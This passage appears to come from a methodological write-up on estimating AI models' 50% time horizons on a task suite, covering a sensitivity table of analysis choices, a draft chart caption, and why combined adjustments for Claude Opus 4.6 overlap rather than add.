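| Analysis choice | Correction for random errors in human times | 8 hours |
| Analysis choice | Private tasks only | 7 hours |
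| Analysis choice | Failed human attempts included | roughly 15 to 18 hours |
| Combination | Shared slope, corrected times and private tasks | 6 hours |

The row for failed human attempts applies ErnestScribbler's increase of 28 to 47% to METR's 12 hours, which assumes that this AI model's estimate would rise about as much, in percentage terms, as those of other models. All the other changes in the table lower the estimate, so leaving this row out would suggest that the true value can only be shorter. The old figure of 14.5 hours doesn't belong in the table because it came from a mistake rather than a reasonable choice.

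A chart caption could read:

> Dots show 50% time horizons on TH1.1 (March 2026 fit). Thick bars show 50% intervals and thin bars show 95% intervals, covering uncertainty from the choice of tasks and chance in the runs. Open circles show other analyses of the same data. The bars don't include shared errors in human times or differences between these tasks and everyday work. Overlap between bars isn't a sound basis for ranking AI models, because the models all attempt the same tasks.

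### Why the adjustments don't add up

The adjustments in the table have to be made together to find their combined effect. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shared slope lowers the published horizon by 30%, the correction for human times by 36% and the removal of public tasks by 40%. When Barry made all three changes together, the horizon was 5.6 hours. Applying the three reductions one after another gives 3.2 hours, and adding them gives a reduction of 106%, which would make the horizon negative.

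The adjustments partly overlap. Errors in human times flatten the curve, and using a shared slope already undoes much of that flattening, so correcting the times afterwards lowers the horizon by only another 6%.

The interval of 5 to 66 hours already reflects part of the effect of leaving out public tasks, because some resamples happen to omit most of the ones that Claude Opus 4.6 did well on. Shifting the whole interval down by the combined adjustment would count that part twice. It would also keep the interval's old width, although a shared slope should make very long horizons rarer among the resamples.

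To calculate a combined interval, the program would draw the tasks and runs as before in each resample, then also choose a curve, a treatment of human times and a rule for including tasks. Kwa and colleagues varied their analysis in a similar way when they forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon. The evaluator would have to decide how often to choose each option, and those weights would affect the result, so the evaluator would still need to report the separate table beside the combined interval.
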